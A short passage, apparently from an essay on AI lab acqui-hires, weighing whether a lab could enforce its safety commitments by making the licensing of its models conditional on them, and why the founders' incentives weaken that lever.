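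Such a lab could refuse to license its models unless the hiring firm accepted its safety commitments. This would give the commitments some force after the team left, at least for the licensed technology. But hiring firms often want the people more than the licence, and the founders negotiating the terms would usually be about to join the hiring firm themselves.
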